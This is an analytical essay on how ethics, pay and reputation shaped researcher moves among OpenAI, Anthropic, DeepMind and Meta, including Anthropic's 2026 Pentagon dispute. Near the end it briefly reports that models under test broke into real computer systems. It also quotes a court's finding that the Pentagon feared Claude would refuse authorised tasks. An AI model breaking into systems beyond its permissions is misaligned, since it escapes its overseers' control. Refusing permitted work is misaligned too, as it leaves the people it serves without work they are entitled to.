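Palantir and Anduril appeal to engineers who want to defend their country. OpenAI's founders appealed to researchers who worried about who would control AI, partly because Google and Facebook could pay more. In 2025, Meta offered researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic far more than they were earning, and OpenAI lost many more of them than Anthropic.

### OpenAI's first recruits

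In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. He thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". He expected to recruit many of the top 50 people in the field. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, but the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Los Alamos had paid its recruits about what they earned before.

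*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these emails, which became public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's posts. In December, before the founders announced the laboratory, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". In his draft, Musk admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, and said he hoped the goal and structure would matter most to the best people. Altman kept these lines when he rewrote the draft.

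On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. He asked Musk whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought the mission motivated all of them, but more money would reassure them. An hour later he reported that the staff felt great and were saying DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

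In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, sent Musk figures on what rivals were paying or offering:

| Researcher | Pay elsewhere, per year | OpenAI's salary and bonus |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 offered by DeepMind, perhaps negotiable to $300,000 | $275,000 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | about $1.25 million offered verbally by Facebook | $275,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 at Google, mostly in stock | $275,000 |
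| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in stock | $300,000 |

The founding team also received a stake in Y Combinator, so the real pay gaps were somewhat smaller. Even so, Zaremba seems to have given up several hundred thousand dollars a year. In a 2016 Wired article, reproduced on cur.at, he said the "borderline crazy" offers from rivals had put him off. Schulman gave up little or nothing. Goodfellow joined in 2016 but was back at Google a year later. Tulloch nearly accepted but worried about the pay cut and stayed at Facebook.

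At the launch, Musk had told the team that they were outgunned but had "right on our side", which he said counted for a lot. When he saw Brockman's figures, he replied, "Let's go higher." OpenAI's purpose probably let it hire some people for less than Google or Facebook would have had to pay, but the founders did not count on that purpose to keep them without a raise. The recruits also got freedom from product deadlines and the chance to work with Ilya Sutskever, whom Google had tried hard to keep. Musk called Sutskever's recruitment "the linchpin for OpenAI being successful" (Mollman, 2023).

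OpenAI also promised to share its research. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". In a post about its dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) quoted this passage but ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. The email does not fully support that conclusion, but anyone who joined because of the openness was relying on a policy that Sutskever already expected to change. Some of these people may have been drawn by career benefits rather than moral reasons, since publishing helps a researcher's career.

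### The founding of Anthropic

At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found Anthropic. Journalists often say the group left because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Amodei disputes part of this in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, recorded in 2024. He denies that they left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or a dislike of commercialisation, since he had helped to build and sell the language model GPT-3 himself. He wanted a company where safety would not "just be something we say because it helps with recruiting".

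His complaint was mainly about trust. In an interview quoted by Business Today (2026), he said he saw no point in arguing with people he didn't trust and who wanted something different. Before he left, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, according to an account quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. Above all, he wanted to preserve a promise in OpenAI's charter that if a safety-conscious project was close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it.

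Dario Amodei also had more ordinary grievances. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that he and Brockman fought over control of the language models and that he repeatedly felt sidelined, for example when colleagues left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama. Daniela Amodei described leaving OpenAI more positively to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026): "We were running towards something versus running away from something." Starting Anthropic also gave its founders control and large shareholdings, though in 2020 they could not know what the shares would be worth.

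This group started a direct rival, unlike the people who left Google over military work. OpenAI still launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 four months later, although it had lost several of the people most responsible for GPT-3. The departures hurt OpenAI more later, when Anthropic began to hire OpenAI's staff.

### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman as a member of the board, also signed the letter. Altman returned within a week.

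Almost all of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in November 2023, after the board had accused him of dishonesty. This is weaker evidence against the idea that AI researchers leave employers whose leaders they can't trust than it appears, because the board had given staff hardly any details. According to Lazzaro, Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, waited until May 2024 to say publicly that he had not told the board about ChatGPT's release in advance and had misinformed it about safety processes. Two later directors disputed her description of him, saying they had found him "highly forthcoming". At the time of the dismissal, many employees could sincerely have believed that the board, rather than Altman, was behaving badly, and their letter accused it of undermining OpenAI's mission.

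The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale would probably not have gone ahead if the company collapsed. Microsoft had promised to match their pay if they moved, so signing the letter carried little risk. Some later told reporters that colleagues had pressed them to sign. Loyalty, equity and belief in the mission were all reasons to sign, so it is impossible to tell from the number of signatures which mattered most.

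OpenAI employees' threat to leave worked because the board could not have replaced 700 people. At Google in 2026, by contrast, about half a percent of the staff signed the main letter against the Pentagon deal, and no rival had offered to hire them all together. OpenAI's employees never had to carry out their threat, so their letter shows only what they said they would do.

### Leike and Schulman

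Jan Leike resigned six months later. He and Sutskever, who left the same week, had led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*).

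His move to Anthropic is close to the ideal test, because he changed employers but kept almost the same job. But OpenAI had never given his team the resources it had promised, so he may also have expected more computing power at Anthropic. For a safety researcher, objections to an employer's priorities are hard to separate from the wish for more computing power, because he would think a company that gives safety research too little of it has the wrong priorities.

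John Schulman followed him in August 2024. Schulman wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, and to return to hands-on technical work. According to The Independent's *ChatGPT creator quits OpenAI to join arch rival AI startup Anthropic*, he said he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI" and described the company's leaders as very committed to it. He therefore shouldn't be counted among those who left in protest. He stayed at Anthropic for about six months before joining a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief (Fortune, 2025).

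### SignalFire's figures

A few famous moves can't show which way most engineers were going. SignalFire (2025), an investment firm, published the most widely quoted numbers. It found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and that between DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. It also estimated the retention rate, here the share of hires still with the company after two years:

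| Company | Two-year retention rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% |

SignalFire took the retention figures from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and often forget to update. It tracks workers to help the start-ups it invests in, and its report is partly an advertisement for that service. It did not publish the number of moves behind either ratio, so 8 to 1 could mean 160 people against 20, or 16 against 2.

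The ratios also need correcting for company size. SignalFire's "eight times more likely" sounds like a comparison of rates, but its methods description doesn't mention adjusting for the number of engineers at each company. If it only counted moves, the larger company would lose more people even if both were equally attractive. For example, if OpenAI had 3,000 engineers and Anthropic 1,000, and 2 percent of each group moved to the other company in a year, 60 people would leave OpenAI for Anthropic and 20 would go the other way, a ratio of 3 to 1. With those headcounts, a ratio of 8 to 1 would mean that OpenAI's engineers were moving at 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.7, times the rate of Anthropic's.

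Length of service matters too. New employees rarely leave, partly because they often wait a year before they own any of their shares. Amodei said in the podcast that Anthropic grew from 300 people to around 950 during 2024, so most of its staff were new. Suppose that only 400 of Anthropic's 1,000 engineers had been there long enough to think about leaving, compared with 2,400 of OpenAI's 3,000.

| Assumption | Ratio if both groups move at the same rate | How many times as high OpenAI's rate is, if the ratio is 8 to 1 |
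|---|---|---|
| Companies of equal size | 1 to 1 | 8 |
| 3,000 and 1,000 engineers | 3 to 1 | 2.7 |
| 2,400 and 400 who might leave | 6 to 1 | 1.3 |

Anthropic is still ahead, but by much less than the headline suggests. The DeepMind ratio is harder to explain away. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that DeepMind made some researchers wait six to twelve months on full pay before joining a rival, which should have reduced its losses. But DeepMind was much older, and SignalFire thought DeepMind's long-serving staff were ready for a change.

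Anthropic's retention rate was barely higher than DeepMind's. If Anthropic's rate is based on about 200 people, chance could easily move it by three percentage points. The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is stronger evidence of a real difference, and founder retention fits the same pattern. Amodei said in 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders were still there, while The Information counted only three of OpenAI's original 11 still at the company.

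To explain this, SignalFire mentioned autonomy, flexible working and the popularity of Anthropic's Claude models among programmers, but not ethics. Nolan added Anthropic's commitment to safety, with Leike as her example. Employees also had a financial reason to join and stay, since investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, more than three times its value a year earlier.

### Meta's offers

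In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began recruiting for a new group, Superintelligence Labs, often contacting researchers himself. Reports in June described signing bonuses of $100 million (Fortune, 2025). The Wired journalist Kylie Robison could not verify that figure and thought such sums were probably spread over several years (TBPN Digest, *WIRED's Kylie Robison on the OpenAI AGI paper suppression*, 2025). Benjamin Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, believed the offers were real and called them "pretty cheap" for what such people could produce (Wccftech). Later reports put some packages at several hundred million dollars.

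OpenAI lost the most people. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), a count that software compiled from press reports, lists 41 direct moves between frontier laboratories up to August 2026. Of these, 24 were to Meta, including 13 in June 2025. Three of the people who moved to Meta that month made up OpenAI's entire Zurich office. They probably decided together, so their moves are closer to one moral or financial judgement than to three.

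While Altman was telling staff that missionaries would beat mercenaries, OpenAI was paying more. It had already offered some researchers retention bonuses of over $2 million, and extra equity of $20 million or more, to stop them joining Sutskever's new company. It responded to Meta's recruiting with further bonuses, and in December it stopped making new employees wait for their first shares.

Anthropic refused to change its pay because Amodei thought it would be unfair to reward only the people Meta had happened to approach. He said that someone should not earn ten times more than an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg threw a dart and hit their name, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. He later recalled telling staff, "you're here for the mission", and that anyone who wanted to leave could. Amodei said Anthropic lost only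 two people to Meta, while OpenAI lost "several dozen", according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Low (2026) in *Anthropic's Standoff With Pentagon Has Provided Talent War Advantage*. TechRepublic names the two as Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin.

Public records support the direction of this claim but not its full size. Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* (2026), another count, lists 12 researchers who went from OpenAI to Meta that year. The rest could be less prominent engineers whose moves the press didn't cover. If "several dozen" means 36 and the company sizes assumed earlier are right, Meta hired 1.2 percent of OpenAI's engineers and 0.2 percent of Anthropic's.

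That sixfold difference is the best evidence so far that Anthropic's staff were unusually hard to lure away with money, but it doesn't account for how many people Meta approached at each company. If Meta approached 200 people at OpenAI and 12 at Anthropic, then 18 percent accepted at OpenAI and 17 percent at Anthropic, and the difference would reflect how many people Meta approached rather than how willing they were to leave. Amodei says Meta's few successes at Anthropic were "not for lack of trying" and that some of his staff wouldn't even talk to Zuckerberg, but he has not said how many people Meta approached.

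Anthropic's employees also had more to lose by moving. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion in September, while OpenAI's rose from $300 billion in March to $500 billion in October. An employee with $10 million of Anthropic shares in March would have had up to $30 million by September just by staying. Nobody could be sure of that in June, but employees often expect their company to do well. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that by 2026 Anthropic was asking job candidates a blunt question about money and mission, so its managers evidently didn't assume they knew the answer.

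At least three of Meta's recruits had quit its new group by the end of August 2025, and two of them had returned to OpenAI after less than a month. Meta has not published how many have left since. It also kept hiring, and its recruits from younger companies included Andrew Tulloch, according to Fortune (2026). Tulloch had co-founded Murati's start-up, and OpenAI had tried and failed to recruit him in 2016.

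### Will rivals copy a careful laboratory?

Amodei wants Anthropic's hiring advantage to be temporary. He asks recruits to tell the employers they turned down what attracted them to Anthropic, so that those employers will copy it. He calls this strategy a "race to the top" because Anthropic then has to find a new way to attract people.

Amodei's main example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. One of Anthropic's early teams worked on it under Chris Olah, a co-founder who had pioneered the field, although it had no commercial use for years. Amodei says this work drew recruits, and that rivals then set up teams of their own. He admits that some did so because the research inspired them or because they did not want to look irresponsible. Olah had also worked on interpretability at Google and OpenAI before Anthropic existed, so rivals might have taken it up even without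 the threat of losing recruits to Anthropic.

The argument works best for practices that are cheap to copy. Suppose a rival loses 20 researchers a year to the careful laboratory and would have to pay each a $2 million bonus to stay. Copying whatever attracts them could save the rival up to $40 million a year, so a $10 million interpretability team would be worth funding. But delaying a new model for six months of safety tests might cost billions in lost sales, so the rival would do better to pay the bonuses. OpenAI's response to Meta shows that a frontier laboratory will spend heavily on retention when it has to.

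A company may also drop a practice it adopted to attract staff once it no longer needs the practice for that purpose. Sutskever expected this to happen with OpenAI's openness. Amodei argues that researchers are sophisticated and look at substance, which should make it less effective for a company to copy a practice only in appearance. But OpenAI's early recruits were sophisticated too, and most of them could not see the founders' messages to one another.

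A more serious objection is that the people a careful laboratory attracts also help build more powerful AI, which speeds up the race that worries them. Amodei's career is an example. At OpenAI, he and his collaborators worked on training models from human feedback, partly for safety. The same method made chatbots much more useful, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. When the group left, it founded Anthropic, another frontier laboratory. Fortune calls Anthropic's commercial success "profoundly ironic" for a company founded partly out of concern about commercial pressure.

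Amodei answers that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that others will copy a company only if it stays among the leaders. If he is right, good researchers who stay out of the race leave it to less careful people. Altman made much the same case to Musk in 2015, when he wanted someone other than Google to get there first.

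## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the hiring of 2026

In late February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models, and a day later OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. This gave researchers who cared about military uses of AI a new reason to distinguish between the two companies, while the companies' research, equipment and pay were much the same as the week before. The dispute is therefore the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of whether moral standing attracts AI talent. One senior researcher moved from OpenAI to Anthropic within days and praised its values. But the others who changed laboratories later that year gave different reasons or none, and the best hiring figures come mostly from before the dispute.

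### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was willing to work with the military. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The armed forces used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. But Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

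Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a later court opinion. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. Amodei refused on 26 February.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and said the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was more practical. He thought these weapons might prove critical to national defence but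 that current models were too unreliable to run them, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve them. This position would only partly reassure a researcher who rejects autonomous weapons altogether.

On 27 February President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security. Amodei said the government had never before applied this label to an American company. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

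Hegseth argued that the military needs to be free to use commercial AI in any lawful operation, and that a supplier's restrictions could make an operation fail. Amodei agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that his two exceptions had not hindered it so far. Someone who thinks an elected government should set these limits could reasonably consider the Pentagon's position more legitimate, and some AI researchers presumably do.

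### OpenAI's agreement

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claims that its agreement has stronger safeguards than Anthropic's earlier contract. The company lists three uses it will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The models run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon can't install them on a drone. OpenAI also controls the software that checks how people use the models, and its staff with security clearance are involved in the work.

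The contract allows the models to be used for "all lawful purposes". It bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) calls this softer than Anthropic's demands because it leaves room for interpretation. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. On 2 March, OpenAI added wording that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies, which had been one of Amodei's main worries.

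OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab, and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. OpenAI's employees could therefore read the same documents and disagree about whether their company had behaved worse than Anthropic. Those who thought OpenAI's safeguards would work had little moral reason to leave.

Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to hold to Anthropic's two limits. A smaller group of AI professionals, including Google's Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in a court brief. These people could publicly support Anthropic's position without leaving their jobs to work there.

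### Where the case stands

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had issued designations against it under two laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations as unlawful retaliation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that the government had acted on "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

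On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to ABC News, she held that a supplier that is open about enforcing its limits does not pose the kind of danger that allows the government to blacklist it.

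On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still undecided on 20 November, according to Morse (2026) in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*. He thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This matters for recruitment because recruits have more reason to believe a company holds a principle when it has lost money by keeping to it. OpenAI, by contrast, gave up little with its early promise to share its research. Despite Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon had an agreement with OpenAI the next day and with several other AI companies by May.

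### Kalinowski and Schwarzer

Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware and operations in OpenAI's robotics division, resigned in early March over the Pentagon agreement. NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) quotes her as saying that AI has an important role in national security, but that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". eWeek's *OpenAI Robotics Leader Resigns, Says Ethical 'Lines' Were Crossed in Pentagon Deal* reports that in a later post she called her objection "a governance concern first and foremost" and said that such agreements were too important to rush.

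Kalinowski also wrote that she had "deep respect" for Sam Altman and was proud of what the team had built. She objected mostly to how OpenAI had made its decision, and she might have stayed if it had spent longer defining the limits first. She still clearly resigned on moral grounds, since she gave no other reason and left a senior job.

Anthropic gained nothing from Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation from OpenAI. She said she would take time off and then continue working on "responsible physical AI", which means robots and other devices. OpenAI told The Decoder that she was not a researcher, and it had no plans to replace her, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI robotics lead Caitlin Kalinowski quits over Department of Defense deal* (2026). Companies have an interest in playing down losses, but her departure is weak evidence about research talent in any case.

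Max Schwarzer's move is more relevant. He was OpenAI's vice president of research, and he announced that he was joining Anthropic in the same week that it received Hegseth's letter. exchange4media's *OpenAI's VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026) reprints most of what he wrote. He gave several reasons:

- He wanted to return to hands-on work in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and had been thinking about going back to technical research "for quite some time".
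- Many of the people he most trusted and respected had joined Anthropic in the previous couple of years.
- He wanted to support his friends there "at this important time".
- Anthropic's "talent, research taste and values" had impressed him.

Schwarzer did not mention the Pentagon, though he may have had the dispute in mind when he wrote about an important time. He listed "values" last of three things he admired, and he wrote more about his friends and the research. His friends may have moved for moral reasons, in which case Anthropic's reputation helped recruit him indirectly. But they may have moved for the research, and he would have followed them anyway.

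The timing is also inconclusive. Senior people rarely arrange a new job in a week, so he had probably been talking to Anthropic before the dispute became public. But he didn't withdraw when the president turned against the company. He also gave up a vice president's title to become an ordinary member of the technical staff, which fits his wish to do research again.

### The famous moves of 2026

Several of the best-known researchers in AI changed jobs over the next five months. The table includes Schwarzer for comparison.

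| Researcher | Move | Month | What they said about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Schwarzer | OpenAI to Anthropic | March | Research, trusted colleagues, values |
| Andrej Karpathy | Independent work to Anthropic | May | The next few years will be "especially formative"; wanted to return to research |
| John Jumper | Google DeepMind to Anthropic | June | Called DeepMind a "special place" |
| Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel | Google DeepMind to Anthropic | Summer | No reason reported |
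| Noam Shazeer | Google to OpenAI | June | Excited to work with an "exceptional team" |
| Lilian Weng | Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI | July | Her health; wanted a more focused job |

Of the seven, only Schwarzer is reported to have said anything about values. The others may have considered ethics without saying so, since people who leave a company usually want to stay on good terms with their old colleagues. But the people who joined Anthropic could have praised its principles without criticising anyone, as Schwarzer did, and most of them seem not to have.

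Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had spent recent years teaching people about AI online. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), he joined the team that carries out the first and largest stage of training Claude. His task was to start a group that uses Claude to speed up that research. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* reports that Weng went to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. Although their employers have different reputations, Karpathy and Weng took on similar work, and many safety researchers consider AI that improves itself one of the greatest dangers in the field.

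Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and Adler and Pritzel had worked on it with him. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that DeepMind had moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other projects in the previous year, and that 13 of the 29 had left the company. The three men may have gone to Anthropic partly because their old team was shrinking. Adler and Pritzel left soon after Jumper, so their choices may not have been independent of his.

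Shazeer's move to OpenAI is hard to explain by ethics. Less than two years earlier, Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him and his team back from a start-up, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). He joined OpenAI less than four months after it signed the Pentagon agreement, so any harm the agreement did to the company's reputation did not prevent it from recruiting one of the most sought-after people in AI.

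Dean had signed the brief for Anthropic, but when he left Google in August he went to his own start-up, Discovery Loop.

### Zeki's figures

Famous people are a small part of any laboratory, so broader figures are more useful. Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Its main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people who join an employer in a period divided by the number who leave. Nolan reports these figures:

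| Company | Period | Arrivals for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | second quarter of 2023 | about 12 |
| Google DeepMind | third quarter of 2026 | about 2 |

Anthropic's lead is large, but the dispute can't have caused it, because the figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all describe the year before. They would make a good baseline, but Nolan gives no matching figures for 2026. DeepMind's ratio covers a period that runs into 2026 but starts in spring 2023, almost three years before the dispute and three years before Google signed its own classified agreement.

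Fast growth also raises the ratio, even when a company is no better at keeping its researchers. Suppose two laboratories each have 100 researchers and each lose 10 in a year. One grows by 10 percent, so it hires 20 people and has a ratio of 2 to 1. The other grows by 150 percent, so it hires 160 people and has a ratio of 16 to 1.

Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. Zeki found that the number of researchers and engineers grew by about 152 percent a year at Anthropic and 97 percent at OpenAI. If those averages held in 2025, Anthropic had a net gain of 152 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year. With 22 arrivals for each departure, the net gain was 21 people per departure, so about 7 people left (152 ÷ 21). The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21 departures (97 ÷ 4.7).

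On this estimate, OpenAI lost people at about three times Anthropic's rate in 2025. The difference is real and consistent with SignalFire's retention figures and Anthropic's small losses to Meta. But part of it must be because more of Anthropic's staff were new, and new employees rarely leave.

Zeki's figures on where DeepMind's staff went cover the twelve months to August 2026, about half of which came after the dispute. Anthropic took 25 percent of the researchers and engineers who left, Meta 21 percent and OpenAI 14 percent. Anthropic's reputation may help to explain its lead, but Meta came a close second even though AI researchers had trusted it the least of the American technology companies in the 2019 survey. A company that offers money and ambitious projects can evidently attract almost as many of DeepMind's staff as Anthropic does.

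The best test would compare Anthropic's and OpenAI's job-offer acceptance rates in the months before and after 27 February. If Anthropic's rate rose from 70 to 80 percent while OpenAI's stayed at 70, the 10-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of the dispute's effect, since industry-wide changes would have affected both companies. Neither company has published these rates. A 2026 Wall Street Journal headline credited the standoff with giving Anthropic an advantage in the talent war, but the figures that are public are not enough to confirm it.

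### Shares, research and strong models

Even a researcher who didn't care about ethics had a strong financial reason to join Anthropic. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI was hoping for a valuation of more than $1 trillion, about twice its value in October 2025. Someone who joined Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 could therefore have seen the value of their shares rise about tenfold in a year, far more than at OpenAI.

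Few people could have predicted such a large rise, but anyone following the industry could see that Anthropic's sales were growing quickly and its models were among the best. Such success also makes a laboratory more interesting to work for. Karpathy wanted to be at the frontier during what he thought would be decisive years, and only a few companies could offer him that.

The current and former DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan gave similar explanations for the departures there. They mentioned rivals' cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale, and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. DeepMind had also made publishing harder and moved people from open-ended science to improving Gemini. One former engineer said that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". That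 complaint about a broken promise may be partly moral, but it doesn't concern weapons or surveillance.

The dispute should have made Anthropic less attractive to people who cared only about money. In the first week of March the president and the defence secretary were attacking the company, and nobody knew how much business it would lose. Senior researchers kept joining anyway. Admiration for the refusal may have made up for the extra risk, or recruits may have expected the damage to be small. Amodei assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected and applied only to work done directly for Pentagon contracts.

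### Resignations from Anthropic

Anthropic's own staff have also strained its reputation. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team, resigned in February 2026, before Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms. In an open letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern what people do.

Jacob Coxon made a more direct attack when he resigned in September. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood the dangers well, he said, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

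Two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees worried more. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

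Coxon resigned after a summer in which models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing broke into real computer systems, and both companies paused some training while they investigated. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories, including senior people at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for ways to slow down automated AI development. So many people who share Coxon's worries have chosen to stay at their companies and argue for change.

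### Do admired employers attract people who will leave in protest?

An employer that recruits people through its principles should expect them to react strongly if it seems to abandon those principles. In the earlier model of job choice, one researcher gave up $40,000 a year for each point of moral rating and her colleague gave up only $2,000. Suppose both rate Anthropic at +3 when they join and later lower that to −1. The job is then worth $160,000 a year less to the first researcher, who may well resign, but only $8,000 less to her colleague, who will probably not look for another. If a good reputation attracts more people like the first researcher, the employer will have more staff who might leave in protest.

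Sofia Liguori's resignation from DeepMind, a lab she had admired, fits this. Coxon's case looks similar, though nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the company's reputation influenced his move from OpenAI.

But there is little sign that Anthropic has suffered more of these resignations than its rivals. Nolan writes that it had largely avoided public rebukes from departing staff until Coxon's, and that most of the earlier criticism was aimed at OpenAI. Anthropic also lost a much smaller share of its researchers in 2025. People who care a lot about ethics may be less likely than others to leave while they approve of their employer, but may leave suddenly once they no longer do. If so, low departure figures from a good year are weak evidence of how many would leave after a serious disappointment.

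A rival would not necessarily gain from such a walkout. Coxon rated both of his employers badly, and researchers who come to think less of the whole industry have no reason to move from one laboratory to another. They may leave the field, as some of the people who left Google over military work did. Anthropic would then lose researchers while keeping its moral lead over OpenAI.

Money may also be changing who works at Anthropic. Amodei has reportedly warned about recruits who come for the money, and he had no reason to invent this, since it undermines one of the company's main attractions. If he is right, a growing share of the staff will care little about the next moral controversy and will be easier for a richer rival to hire away. The staff who do care can better afford to resign on principle now that their shares have risen so much in value.

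## The United States, China and Russia as places to do research

Moving to another country is much harder for a researcher than moving between AI companies, so a moral objection to a government has to be much stronger before it changes where people live. Governments have also forced scientists to leave, as Germany did, or to come, as the Soviet Union did. Moves between countries are therefore weaker evidence of people's moral judgements than moves between companies.

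### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came from China to the United States in 1935 and became one of its leading rocket experts. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and in 1945 the army sent him to Germany as a colonel to question scientists, including Wernher von Braun. In 1949, as the Communists were winning the civil war in China, Qian decided to become an American citizen, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The forgotten 'spy' case of a rocket scientist*. His wife later said he never applied.

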